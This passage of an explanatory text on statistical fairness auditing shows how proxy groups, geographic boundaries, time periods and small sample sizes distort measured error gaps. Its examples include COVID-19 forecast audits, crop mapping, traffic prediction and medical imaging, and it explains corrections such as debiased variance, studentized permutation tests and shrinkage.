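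As passed, the Act applied this duty from 2 August 2026 in areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Providers should check the consolidated text of the Act for the date that applies to their system.

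The available data often limit which groups an analyst can compare. A bank may know its customers' ages and postcodes but not their ethnicity. The EU AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process this sensitive data to detect bias, under strict conditions, but many organizations have never collected it. An analyst can then ask a sample of people, guess the trait from names and addresses, or use the make-up of each neighbourhood. Guessing tends to make the gap in error between groups look smaller than it is. Suppose two equally large groups have average errors of 4 and 2, and the analyst puts a random 20% of each group in the other one. The measured errors are then 3.6 and 2.4, so the gap appears to be 1.2 instead of 2.

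Splitting the variance into between-group and within-group parts also requires every sample to belong to exactly one group. To study sex, district and season together, an analyst can treat each combination as a group. But two sexes, ten districts and four seasons make 80 groups, and with so many small groups, some will show high error by chance alone.

### Counties as stand-ins for racial groups

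During the COVID-19 pandemic, more than 50 research groups sent predictions to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which shared them with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. *Auditing the fairness of the US COVID-19 forecast hub’s case prediction models* (Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues, 2025) examined 36 teams' weekly forecasts of new cases in 3,067 counties between July 2020 and October 2022.

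Each forecast consisted of seven quantiles, which are case counts that the true number should stay below with a stated probability. Abrar and colleagues scored the quantiles with the pinball loss, which penalizes a miss more heavily in the direction the forecaster called unlikely. Suppose a team gives 100 cases as its 97.5% quantile. If 120 cases occur, the loss is 0.975 × 20 = 19.5, but if 80 occur, it is 0.025 × 20 = 0.5. They averaged the loss over the seven quantiles and divided it by the county's population.

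They could not compute the error for each racial group, because the authorities had not collected the necessary case counts by race. They used counties instead, in two ways.

Abrar and colleagues' simpler method was to calculate an error ratio. They labelled each county by its largest racial or ethnic group, then divided the loss in Hispanic counties, for example, by the loss in White counties. A ratio above 1 means the forecasts were worse for Hispanic counties. One team's model had a median ratio of 1.28, with a range of 1.23 to 1.33 across pandemic phases and forecast lead times. Another team's had a median of 1.59 and a range of 1.17 to 4.77.

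The main regression estimated how error changes with each group's share of a county's population while holding other factors fixed, including the state, the share of residents over 65, some measures of health and the type of model. A separate regression compared counties by how urban they were.

| Difference in error | All forecasts | 7 days ahead | 14 days | 21 days | 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
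| Hispanic share, against White | +21.6% | +29.8% | +24.6% | +18.5% | +16.8% |
| Black share, against White | −2.4% | −6.3% | −3.1% | −1.3% | 0.0% |
| Asian share, against White | −48.5% | −77.2% | −62.3% | −38.7% | −20.1% |
| Small towns and rural areas, against large metropolitan areas | +6.5% | +13.3% | +9.1% | +4.9% | +2.0% |
| Small and medium metropolitan areas, against large ones | +2.7% | +4.8% | +3.1% | +2.2% | +1.5% |

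Of the three minority groups, only the Hispanic share was associated with higher error overall. The gaps narrowed as the lead time grew, even though the forecasts got worse, with error 30% higher at 28 days than at 7. Abrar and colleagues suggest that flaws in the data for some communities matter less once every county is hard to predict. An analyst who tested only the four-week forecasts would have found almost no rural disadvantage.

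Abrar and colleagues describe 21.6% as the increase in error for every 1% increase in the Hispanic share. This can hardly be right, because the effects multiply, and a county with a share 10 points higher would have about seven times the error. The figure makes sense if the share runs from 0 to 1 in the calculation. A wholly Hispanic county would then have 21.6% more error than a wholly White one, and a difference of 10 points would go with about 2% more error. The regression predicts the square root of the loss, so a 21.6% difference corresponds to roughly 48% in the loss itself. The Asian figures are the least reliable, because the average county is 1.5% Asian and an estimate for a wholly Asian county lies far outside the data.

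A county-level label also describes individual residents poorly. A county that is 40% Hispanic, 35% White and 25% Black counts as Hispanic in the error ratio, although most of its residents are not. The regression avoids that problem by using each group's share of the population, but it still cannot show who within a county received worse service. Suppose a county's forecast of 100 cases is exactly right, and the health department divides supplies for 100 cases evenly between two neighbourhoods. If 80 cases occur in one and 20 in the other, the first neighbourhood runs short even though the county's error is zero.

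Abrar and colleagues left American Indians and Alaska Natives out of the comparison because this group makes up less than 1% of the population in 79% of counties. Yet official records undercount COVID-19 deaths among them by 33%, compared with 3% for Hispanic people, so the comparison omits a group with some of the worst data. Abrar and colleagues also removed the largest 1% of losses to stabilize the regression, which is statistically reasonable but discards the worst failures. They scored forecasts against reported cases, so where few people could get a test, a model that predicted the low reported number would look accurate however many people were ill.

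### How boundaries change the result

Counties raise a further problem because their borders were drawn for reasons unrelated to disease. Statistics about areas depend on how large the areas are and where their boundaries lie, which geographers call the modifiable areal unit problem. The following grid shows the absolute error of a forecast at sixteen places, with a patch of poor forecasts in the middle.

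```
1  1  1  1
1  5  5  1
1  5  5  1
1  1  1  1
```

The average error is 2 however an analyst divides the map, but the spread between areas depends entirely on the division.

| Division | Group errors | Between-group variance | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right halves | 2, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Four quarters | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Four columns | 1, 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Centre and edge | 5, 1 | 3 | 4 |
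| Sixteen single places | 5 at four places, 1 at twelve | 3 | 4 |

Each quarter and each column contains four places, so the difference between them comes only from where the boundaries are drawn. An official who wanted the service to look fair could report the figures for the quarters, while a critic could report those for the centre and the edge, and both sets of figures would be correct.

Dividing the map as finely as possible makes random misses count as differences between places. It is better to use boundaries that matter for the decision, such as the districts in which a city allocates ambulances, and then check whether the finding holds under other reasonable divisions.

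### Averaging over many maps

Xie, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness by “Where”*, turned that check into a measure. They divide the map into a grid of rows and columns, compute the variance of the model's performance across the cells, repeat this for many grids and average the variances. In their experiment, a model identified crops from satellite images of about 6,700 square kilometres of California's Central Valley. They used all 24 grids of up to five rows and five columns, excluding the undivided map.

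The crop example also shows why a map is useful. Xie and colleagues trained the same model twice to recognize tomato fields. The overall F1 score, which combines the share of tomato fields found with the share of reported tomato fields that are correct, was 0.573 in one run and 0.572 in the other. They use the two runs to illustrate that a model can improve in one region and get worse in another while the overall score barely changes.

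When they use the measure in training, Xie and colleagues compare each cell with the average of an ordinary version of the model rather than the new model's own average. A model that is equally bad everywhere therefore scores poorly, which it would not do under plain variance.

Averaging makes the result less dependent on any one grid. Xie and colleagues report that the method effectively reduced this sensitivity on real crop data, but the sixteen-place example shows that it does not remove it. With one, two or four rows and columns, there are eight ways to divide the map, not counting the undivided one. For the patch in the centre, the eight variances are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 3, and their average is 0.875. If the same patch is moved to a corner, where it fills one of the quarters, the average rises to 2, even though only the patch's position relative to the grid lines has changed.

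Sacharidis and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Spatial Fairness*, object that the measure suits only regularly spaced locations and does not identify which regions have the problem. The pixels of a satellite image are regularly spaced, but people are concentrated in cities. Suppose a model is wrong for 20% of people everywhere. The measured error rate will typically be within about 2 percentage points of that in a cell with 400 people, but off by about 18 points in a cell with five. Thinly populated cells therefore raise the variance even though the model is equally accurate everywhere.

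Their alternative is a scan test, which epidemiologists developed to find hotspots of disease. The test compares how well the results fit a single error rate for the whole map with how well they fit two rates, one inside a candidate region and one outside. Suppose 20 of 100 predictions are wrong, and a region with 20 of the predictions has 10 of the errors. The error rate is 50% inside the region and 12.5% outside. The results are about 420 times as probable with those two rates as with a single rate of 20%. The test finds the region where this ratio is highest, then shuffles the results among the locations many times to estimate how often chance alone produces a ratio at least as high.

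Because the scan identifies a region, it is more useful than an average to someone who has to fix the model. Sacharidis and colleagues applied it to differences in a model's outcomes, but it works the same way for right and wrong predictions. An analyst must still decide which regions to scan. Lettich, Nascimento and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns*, point out that Sacharidis and colleagues did not measure how reliably the test finds a problem region, and that it is still unclear how well the test withstands changes in boundaries.

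Lettich and colleagues also criticize the variance measure because it requires the true answers and because a region's poor accuracy may come from scarce or noisy data. Nobody can measure error without the true answers, so needing them is a drawback only for someone who wants to compare outcomes. As for the second criticism, people in the region get worse predictions whatever the cause, though the cause affects the remedy.

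All these methods assign each person to one place, usually home. Lettich and colleagues propose grouping people by the combination of places where they regularly spend time. Their method finds where each person stops, selects the areas that matter based on how often and how long the person stays there, and searches for combinations of areas whose visitors get different results. In their illustration, a bank's model approves 40% of people who regularly visit a certain place of worship, a discount supermarket and a particular residential block, against 60% of everyone else, a gap that might not show up if each area were checked separately.

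The same idea applies to prediction error. If pollution forecasts are off by 1 unit where a person sleeps and by 5 where the same person works, the average error over 16 hours at home and 8 at work is 2.3, while a map based on home addresses shows 1. However, Lettich and colleagues compare a model's outcomes, not its errors, and they tested the method on thousands of synthetic data sets with unfairness deliberately added. The method also requires detailed records of people's movements, which many organizations should hesitate to collect just for an audit.

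### Islands and coastlines

Test samples can be grouped by physical geography, which does not depend on arbitrary lines. In *No Location Left Behind*, Cai and Balestriero (2025) built FAIR-EARTH, a global dataset of coastlines, temperature, rainfall, carbon dioxide emissions and population. It labels each point by country, landmass size and distance from the coast. They used it to test neural networks that take a latitude and longitude and return a value for that point. In the simplest task, the network predicts whether the point is land or sea.

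With 5,000 training points, the loss of a leading type of network was 0.16 overall, 0.21 on land and 0.11 at sea. On coastlines it was 1.06, and on islands it was 2.74. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. A loss of 0.16 corresponds to a probability of about 85%, and 2.74 to about 6%. Answering "50% land" everywhere would give a loss of 0.69. The network did far worse than that on islands because it gave a high probability to sea. If islands supplied 1% of the test points, their loss would add less than 0.03 to the average.

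More training data helped little, and the island loss was still 2.51 with 30,000 training points. When Cai and Balestriero compared many versions of the network with different settings, those that did better on land tended to do worse on islands. The correlation between the two losses ranged from −0.68 to −0.88, depending on the number of training points.

They trace this trade-off to the way the network represents a location. It first converts the coordinates into a longer list of numbers, called an encoding. The existing encoding used spherical harmonics, wave patterns that each span the whole globe. To represent a small island, the network has to add many fine waves, which leave ripples elsewhere. Cai and Balestriero replaced them with spherical wavelets, short waves confined to one area, so that the network can adjust its predictions for an island without disturbing those for a continent.

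With wavelets, the correlation between land loss and island loss turned positive, between 0.04 and 0.51, so settings that lowered one no longer tended to raise the other. The network also drew sharper island outlines. The overall loss hardly changed, averaging 0.147 with wavelets and 0.152 with harmonics across settings with 5,000 training points. Wavelets did worse near the poles, where their mathematical construction breaks down.

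The results for other tasks and groups are less favourable, and they show how much the verdict depends on the division.

| Loss | Harmonics | Wavelets |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, land | 0.076 | 0.087 |
| Temperature, sea | 0.028 | 0.043 |
| Temperature, islands | 0.041 | 0.049 |
| Temperature, coasts | 0.083 | 0.101 |
| Temperature, worst country | 0.333 (Panama) | 0.232 (Cambodia) |
| Land or sea, worst country | 0.795 (Spain) | 0.816 (Guyana) |

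For temperature, wavelets are worse in all four geographical groups but better for the worst-served country. For land and sea, where they were meant to help, they are better for islands, but the worst-served country does slightly worse. Someone choosing between the two encodings would have to decide whether landforms or countries are the groups that matter.

### Gaps that cancel over time and gaps that add up

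Region and country averages also combine periods when predictions are good with periods when they are bad. In *FairTP*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied this in traffic prediction, where districts with few road sensors tend to get worse forecasts. They proposed one measure for differences at each moment and another for differences that build up over time.

The regional measure is the average gap in percentage error over all pairs of districts at one moment. For m districts with errors E₁ to Eₘ, it is

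2 / (m(m − 1)) × Σ |Eₚ − E_q|, summed over all pairs of districts p and q.

The sensor measure tracks individual road sensors over a period. At each time step, a sensor scores 1 (a "benefit" state) if its percentage error is below a threshold and 0 (a "sacrifice" state) if it is above. The threshold is the error of the same model trained without accounting for fairness. The true traffic is unknown when a forecast is made, so a second network learns to estimate the state as a number between 0 and 1. The measure adds up each sensor's scores over the period and averages the differences between all pairs of sensors.

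An example with two regions over four weeks shows why both are useful. Here a good week is one with an error below 3.

| | Region A's errors | Region B's errors | Average errors, A and B | Average weekly gap | Difference in number of good weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The regions take turns | 1, 5, 1, 5 | 5, 1, 5, 1 | 3 and 3 | 4 | 0 |
| B always does worse | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 1 and 5 | 4 | 4 |
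| B's bad weeks are worse | 1, 1, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 21, 21 | 3 and 11 | 8 | 0 |

The weekly gap is the same whether the regions alternate in having the larger error or B always has it. Counting good weeks separates these two cases, but it doesn't measure how large the error was in a bad week, so it misses the last case. The average error over the whole period does reveal that case. For most checks, a table of each region's average error over the period, beside the weekly gaps, is simpler than the benefit and sacrifice states and loses less information.

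Xia and colleagues added both measures to the training of seven existing traffic models and tested them on data from 938 road sensors in Hong Kong and 716 in San Diego. For one model, the regional measure fell from 1.61 to 0.91 in Hong Kong and from 1.34 to 1.00 in San Diego. Its MAE stayed about the same in Hong Kong, at 1.94 against 1.96, and fell from 19.2 to 14.8 in San Diego. When they trained that model in Hong Kong without the sensor measure, the regional measure stayed low, at 0.88, but the sensor measure rose from 0.06 to 188. So some sensors repeatedly got worse predictions even though the gaps between districts were small at each moment.

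The absolute size of those sensor figures is hard to interpret. The period in the experiments was only three training batches, so under the formula two sensors could differ by at most 3, and the published values must be on some other scale. Three batches is also a short period for a method meant to achieve lasting fairness, and results got worse when Xia and colleagues lengthened it.

In the Forecast Hub data, gaps in error nearly cancel over time. Over the whole period, a higher Black
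share of a county's population was associated with 2.4% lower error. When Abrar and colleagues divided the period into seven phases, it was associated with 113% higher error in the first phase and 42.5% lower error in the fifth. Whether later good forecasts make up for earlier bad ones depends on the harm. A commuter who loses ten minutes one week may gain them back the next, but better forecasts a year later did not help a hospital that ran out of beds in the summer of 2020.

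The length of the periods also affects the measured gaps. In the example where the regions take turns, a weekly table shows gaps of 4 and a fortnightly table shows none. The natural length is the time within which the people affected can make up a loss.

### Groups that nobody recorded

Sometimes the data doesn't label the group that a model serves badly. In medicine, this problem is usually called hidden stratification, a term from *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020), by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues. One of their examples is a program that looks for a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition by inserting a drain, which is visible on the image. The program scored 0.87 overall, where the score is the chance that it ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it. It scored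 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The program therefore did worse on the group that includes untreated patients, for whom finding the condition matters most.

The data recorded only whether each patient had a collapsed lung, so someone had to look at the images and note which ones showed drains before anyone could measure the gap. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest asking specialists in advance which kinds of case might behave differently, having them look through the model's errors for patterns, and using software to group similar cases. The first method depends on what specialists think of, and the second on whether they can see a pattern.

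When data is in columns, such as age and postcode, a program can automatically compute the error for every combination of values and list the combinations with the highest error. The number of combinations grows fast, and 20 yes-or-no columns already give 9,920 groups defined by one, two or three columns. Images and text have no such columns, so the program groups samples that a neural network represents in similar ways and looks for clusters with many errors.

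Such searches can miss most of the subgroups they are meant to find. Eyuboglu and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, set up 1,235 cases in which a model did badly on a known subgroup. Their program, which also tries to describe each group in words, correctly identified 36% of the subgroups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Once a program finds a cluster, someone must still work out what its members share. Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed people the output of two such programs. It helped somewhat compared with a naive baseline, but people still had trouble forming hypotheses about what was going wrong.

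A search over columns cannot find a group whose defining trait is neither recorded in a column nor correlated with one, such as the people with hats in Khani and colleagues' example. A search over images can miss a detail that the network's representation leaves out. Neither search can find errors that are also in the answer key. If the doctors who labelled the X-rays overlooked the same faint signs as the program, each missed patient counts as a correct prediction.

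## Telling real differences from chance in small groups

Some groups will show larger errors than others by luck, however an analyst divides the samples. Suppose model B's ten errors of 11 degrees fall at random over the ten regions, each of which has ten samples. A region's average error is then 1 degree, plus 1 more for each large error in that region. About a third of the regions get none. In roughly half of these random arrangements, at least one region gets three or more, for an average error of 4 degrees or higher. The between-region variance averages about 0.8, although no region is harder to forecast than any other.

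The size of this effect follows from the rule that the variance of an average of n independent samples is the variance of a single sample divided by n. Model B's losses have a variance of 9, so the average of ten has a variance of 0.9. The square root of this variance, here 0.95 degrees, is the standard error. (The variance for the shuffled errors is slightly lower because there are always exactly ten large ones, so a region that gets more leaves fewer for the rest.) Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) gives the same rule as a reason for caution about any fairness figure based on a group with few samples.

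### Removing the part of the variance due to chance

Lum and colleagues recommend the between-group variance largely because its overstatement has an exact formula, so an analyst can subtract it. Suppose there are K groups. Let Yₖ be the measured error or accuracy of group k, μₖ its true value and σₖ² its sampling variance, which is the square of its standard error. A bar marks an average over groups. The noise in Yₖ averages to zero but its square does not, so the expected value of Yₖ² is μₖ² + σₖ². The average over all groups is steadier, and its square has an expected value of μ̄² + Σσₖ² / K². Since Σ(Yₖ − Ȳ)² equals ΣYₖ² − KȲ²,

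expected Σ(Yₖ − Ȳ)² = Σ(μₖ − μ̄)² + Σσₖ² − Σσₖ² / K

Dividing by K − 1 gives

expected measured variance = true variance + average of the σₖ²

The last term is never negative, so the measured variance is too high on average whatever the true values are. The largest gap, the ratio and the entropy index have no such simple formula, but all three also came out too high in simulations.

In one simulated case, a model is right for exactly 80% of people in each of 100 groups, and the analyst tests 50 people per group. The sampling variance of each group's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032, a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points. The measured between-group variance therefore averages 0.0032, although the true value is 0. The worst of the 100 groups will typically show an accuracy of about 66% and the best about 92%, a gap of 26 points due entirely to chance.

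The overstatement also distorts comparisons between ways of grouping people. If the analyst splits 5,000 people evenly into 15 age groups, chance adds about 0.0005 to the variance at 80% accuracy. Splitting the same people into 40 language groups adds about 0.0013. A model that serves everyone equally well would therefore appear more unequal by language than by age.

The corrected estimator subtracts the average estimated sampling variance from the measured variance and replaces any negative result with zero. For right-or-wrong predictions, the estimated sampling variance for each group is Yₖ(1 − Yₖ) / nₖ. For numerical errors, it is the variance of the losses within the group divided by the number of samples. Cochran introduced this estimator in 1954 to combine the results of different experiments. Replacing negative results with zero makes the estimate slightly too high on average when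 the true variance is near zero, but this bias is far smaller than the bias of the uncorrected estimate.

In one of the earlier weather examples, chance would produce about a third of the measured variance between regions. Five of the ten large errors fall in one region and five other regions have one each, so the measured variance is 20 / 9 = 2.22. The sampling variances, calculated from the errors within each region, are 2.78 for the region with five large errors, 1 for each of the five with one, and 0 for the remaining four. Subtracting their average, 0.78, leaves a corrected variance of 1.44.

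### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails

An estimate also needs a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in, say, 95% of cases. The bootstrap is a popular way to get one. The analyst randomly draws a new set of samples from each group, putting each sample back after drawing it, and recalculates the variance. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results serve as the interval.

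For between-group variance this goes badly wrong, because redrawing adds a second layer of noise. The measured accuracies already scatter around the true ones, and the redrawn accuracies scatter around the measured ones. If v is the variance of a single sample within a group of size n, the redrawn average has a variance of

v / n + (v / n)(1 − 1 / n) = 2v / n − v / n²

When 100 groups of 50 all have a true accuracy of 80%, sampling alone produces a variance of about 0.0032 between their measured accuracies. Bootstrap resampling nearly doubles this to 0.0063. Subtracting the sampling variance once still leaves about 0.003, so the bootstrap interval lies above the true value of zero. The double-corrected estimator of Lum and colleagues subtracts the full 2v / n − v / n² from each bootstrap result, where n is the group size and v is the variance of a single correct-or-incorrect outcome, here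 0.16.

They checked how often each kind of 95% interval contained the true variance in 1,000 simulated tests, each with 5,000 people in 100 groups. In the cases with unequal accuracy, the groups' true accuracies ran evenly from 10% to 90%. In the cases with unequal group sizes, each group had between 10 and 90 people.

| Simulated groups | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
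| Equal sizes, equal accuracy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal sizes, equal accuracy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Equal sizes, unequal accuracy | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal sizes, unequal accuracy | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the model treated all groups alike, the ordinary bootstrap reported a disparity every single time.

Lum and colleagues trained a model on 1994 US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They compared its true positive rate, the share of high earners it correctly identified, across eight age groups and five racial groups. The uncorrected intervals excluded zero for both age and race, which an analyst would read as firm evidence of disparity, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. Some groups were tiny, such as people over 85, who made up 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people. Only the high earners among them count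 towards the true positive rate. The model may still work less well for some of these groups, but this test set isn't enough to establish that.

### Comparing the whole distribution of errors

*Error Parity Fairness* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) tests whether errors follow the same distribution in every group, not only whether they have the same average. It first compares the groups' full distributions with the Anderson–Darling test, which is sensitive to differences among the largest errors. If that test finds a difference, the paper compares each pair of groups on mean, variance, skewness, and kurtosis. Skewness shows whether large misses lie mostly in one direction, and kurtosis rises with the number of extreme misses.

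For these comparisons they use permutation tests. Like the scan test for maps, these tests rely on repeated shuffling, but they shuffle the group labels. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the difference between the groups is at least as large as the real one. A difference is conventionally called statistically significant if the p-value is below a level chosen in advance, such as 0.05 or 0.01. If all ten of model B's large errors fall in one region, fewer than one shuffle in a trillion will match that.

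Gursoy and Kakadiaris applied the method to weekly forecasts of new COVID-19 cases in US counties during 2021. The forecasts came from four teams and from an ensemble, which combines many teams' forecasts. They labelled a county White if its share of non-Hispanic White residents was above the national share of just under 60%. They measured each error as a percentage of the actual cases, keeping the sign, and left out any week in which a county had fewer than 100 new cases.

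| Forecast | Mean error, White counties | Mean error, other counties | Standard deviation, White counties | Standard deviation, other counties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia University | −9% | −6% | 40 | 46 |
| Facebook | −30% | −16% | 39 | 46 |
| Johns Hopkins | 0% | 6% | 59 | 112 |
| University of Virginia | 0% | 3% | 55 | 66 |
| Ensemble | −10% | −6% | 33 | 36 |

The means and the overall distributions differed significantly for all five forecasts, and the variances differed significantly for all but the University of Virginia's. Forecasts for White counties were lower relative to the true numbers, while those for the other counties were less consistent. Skewness differed significantly only for the ensemble. Kurtosis did not differ significantly for any forecast, even though the Johns Hopkins values were 940 and 1,550. A few extreme forecasts can produce a difference of that size by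 chance.

Gursoy and Kakadiaris warn that, for most of the forecasts, the difference in variance is small and may not matter in practice. For example, the ensemble's root mean squared error, which combines the mean and standard deviation of its errors, is 34.5% in White counties and 36.5% in the others. Few health departments would plan differently because of that gap. Each forecast had at least 44,000 data points. If these were independent, a gap of about 1 percentage point in the ensemble's mean error would be significant at the 0.01 level. With that much data, the size of a difference is more informative than its p-value.

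Shuffling labels can mislead when the question concerns only one feature, such as the mean, because it mixes the groups together and gives them the same spread even if their real spreads differ. DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, simulated a model that missed 10% of positive cases in each of two groups of 200. Positive cases made up 80% of one group and 20% of the other. A test at the 0.05 level should raise a false alarm 5% of the time, but the ordinary permutation test did so 12.2% of the time and an ordinary bootstrap 10.8%. Dividing each difference by its estimated standard error before comparing it with the shuffled ones, which statisticians call studentizing, brought the permutation test's rate down to 4.9%. *Randomization Inference* (2024) reports the same pattern in its own simulations.

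This affects the COVID-19 results because the smaller group of counties, with about a quarter of the forecasts, also had the more variable errors. With the Johns Hopkins standard deviations, an unstudentized test of the means at the 0.01 level would give a false alarm about 6% of the time. The gap of 6 percentage points is large enough to remain significant after correcting for the unequal variability. It is less clear whether it would remain significant after correcting for related errors, because every calculation so far has assumed independent samples.

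### Errors on neighbouring days and in neighbouring places

A forecast that misses today is likely to miss tomorrow too, because the same weather system is often still there. The second miss then adds little new information about how good the model is in that region. Suppose errors one day apart have a correlation of r, errors two days apart r², and so on. In the variance of a long-run average, each day counts

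1 + 2(r + r² + r³ + …) = (1 + r) / (1 − r)

times as much as an independent day would. Dividing the number of samples by this factor gives the effective sample size:

effective sample size = n × (1 − r) / (1 + r)

If errors have a correlation of 0.7 from one day to the next, a year of daily errors has an effective sample size of 365 × 0.3 / 1.7, or about 64. The true standard error is then 2.4 times the value calculated by treating the 365 days as independent, and many differences that looked significant no longer are. The correlation in this formula is that of the loss being averaged, such as absolute error. If signed errors follow a bell curve centred on zero and have a correlation of 0.7, their absolute values have a correlation of only about 0.45, because errors of 3 degrees too warm and 3 degrees too cold have the same absolute value.

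Samples can also be related because they come from the same person. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) examined the errors of speech-recognition programs on 4,282 audio clips from only 105 speakers. When they treated the clips as independent, they found strong evidence that race and gender interact, meaning that the errors for a group such as Black men could not be explained by adding a race effect to a gender effect. When they instead averaged the errors for each speaker and compared the 105 averages, the separate effects of race and gender remained, but the evidence for an interaction disappeared.

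When clusters are about equal in size, the effective sample size is n / (1 + (m − 1)r), where n is the total number of samples, m is the number of samples per cluster and r is the correlation between samples in the same cluster. If clips from the same speaker had a correlation of 0.3, the 4,282 clips would give about as much information as 330 independent ones.

The county forecasts have both problems, because a team that underestimates a surge in one county will often do so for several weeks in a row and in neighboring counties too. Gursoy and Kakadiaris shuffle labels among individual forecasts without accounting for these correlations, so their p-values are probably too small.

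One remedy, used by Herlihy and colleagues, is to average the errors within each independent unit before testing. For the counties, the analyst would compute one average per county and shuffle labels among counties rather than among weeks. Neighbouring counties also resemble each other, so resampling whole states is safer still.

When the units are stretches of time, the analyst can use a block bootstrap, which draws runs of consecutive days instead of single days. Each block must be long enough for the correlation to fade. If each day's correlation is 0.7 times the previous day's, it falls to 0.08 after a week and below 0.01 after two, so blocks of two weeks or more would be reasonable. Each draw should take the same dates for every region, so that a storm that hit several regions at once still does in the resampled data. The method works poorly with few blocks, and a year of data contains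 only 26 two-week blocks. A year also contains only one winter, so resampling can't show how the model would do in a different one.

Shared storms also make the variance correction subtract too much. The formula of Lum and colleagues assumes that noise is unrelated across groups, but a storm that raises every region's error at once adds to each region's sampling variance without adding to the differences between regions. To compare two regions, the analyst can avoid this by taking the difference between their losses on each day, which cancels the shared part, and then resampling those daily differences in blocks.

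### Borrowing information from similar groups

Small groups are common even in large test sets. Herlihy and colleagues drew a test set of 5,000 hospital patients with diabetes. It contained 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80. Only six of those 620 were Hispanic. Of the 32 combinations of sex, age band and ethnicity, eight had fewer than ten patients and nearly half had fewer than 25.

An estimate for such a group improves if it also draws on other groups, a technique called pooling or shrinkage. A simple version, empirical Bayes, moves each measured value towards the overall average:

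pooled estimate = overall average + w × (measured value − overall average), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ² is the true between-group variance, taken from the corrected estimator, and σ² is the group's sampling variance. Suppose the average accuracy is 80%, the true standard deviation between groups is 5 percentage points, and one group measures 66%. If the group has 50 people, σ² is about 0.0032 and the weight w on the group's own measurement is 0.44, so the pooled estimate is about 74%. With 1,000 people, w is 0.94 and the estimate is about 67%.

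In *Model-based metrics*, Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) use more information about each person. They fit a second model that predicts the first model's scores from people's demographic group, health measures and true outcome. They then simulate many scores for each group and calculate the accuracy measures from those. In tests on simulated heart-disease data and real hospital records, this generally gave better estimates than using each group's own samples, and the gain was largest for the smallest groups. But when the second model was too simple to capture how groups differed, its estimates could be worse, even for some of the larger groups. Miller and colleagues advise checking the second model against held-out data and using each group's own samples instead if it fits poorly.

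Herlihy and colleagues instead fit a regression to the group results. The regression has a term for each sex, age band and ethnicity, a term for every combination, and a few clinical measures. A penalty on the size of the terms keeps most of them near zero unless the data strongly support them. The estimate for a group of six elderly Hispanic women therefore uses results from other women, other people over 80 and other Hispanic patients, but the term for their specific combination lets the estimate differ from that pattern if there is enough evidence.

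On the diabetes data, this regression, empirical Bayes and James–Stein, an older shrinkage formula, were about equally accurate. All three were much more accurate than the plain estimates and more accurate than Miller and colleagues' method, which also gave confidence intervals that were too narrow. The regression's intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Herlihy and colleagues also found that estimating the noise separately in each small group made even the standard intervals too narrow, because spread is hard to estimate from a few samples. Averaging the within-group variance over all groups fixed this.

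More recent work extends pooling to other settings. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato and Akpinar, 2024) estimates how well a language model answers questions on a topic for which the test has few questions. It combines the topic's own result with a prediction from other topics, giving the topic's own result more weight when the topic has more questions. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) also uses patients whose true outcomes are unknown, estimating those outcomes from the scores of several models. Compared with using only patients with known outcomes, this cut the error in the performance estimates by a factor of 5.3 for groups defined by sex, 2.6 for race and 2.4 for age. The method is risky if all the models make the same mistakes, because the estimated outcomes may then contain those mistakes too.

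If a model really fails a small group, pooling pulls that group's result towards the average and makes the failure look milder, which can hide harm to the people this kind of check is meant to protect. The pooled estimates are also less spread out than the true values, so their variance or largest gap will understate the disparity. An analyst should use the corrected variance to measure the overall spread, use pooling for the individual groups, and report each group's raw result and sample count beside the pooled one.

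### When a group is too small to judge

Some groups are so small that even an extreme result can't be distinguished from chance. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) gives the limits for differences in decisions, and similar limits apply to differences in error rates. If a model refuses 30% of all applicants, it must refuse at least six members of a group of ten before the difference is significant at the 0.05 level. If it refuses half of all applicants, it must refuse at least nine of the ten. If it refuses 90%, the difference can't be significant in any group smaller than 35, even when the model refuses every member.

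The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that a model works equally well for a small group. Suppose a model is right for 80% of people in general but for only 70% of a group that has 50 people in the test set. A test at the 0.05 level will miss that difference more than half the time. Among the diabetes patients, Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable variation between groups in how often the model missed people who later returned to hospital. They concluded that the samples were too small to show whether the model served all groups equally.

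An analyst who tests 80 groups at a significance level of 0.05 should expect about four false alarms even if all the groups are equal. Dividing the level by the number of tests prevents most of them, but makes real differences in small groups even harder to detect. It is better to test a few groups chosen in advance at the ordinary level, and treat any differences found among the rest as something to check on new data.

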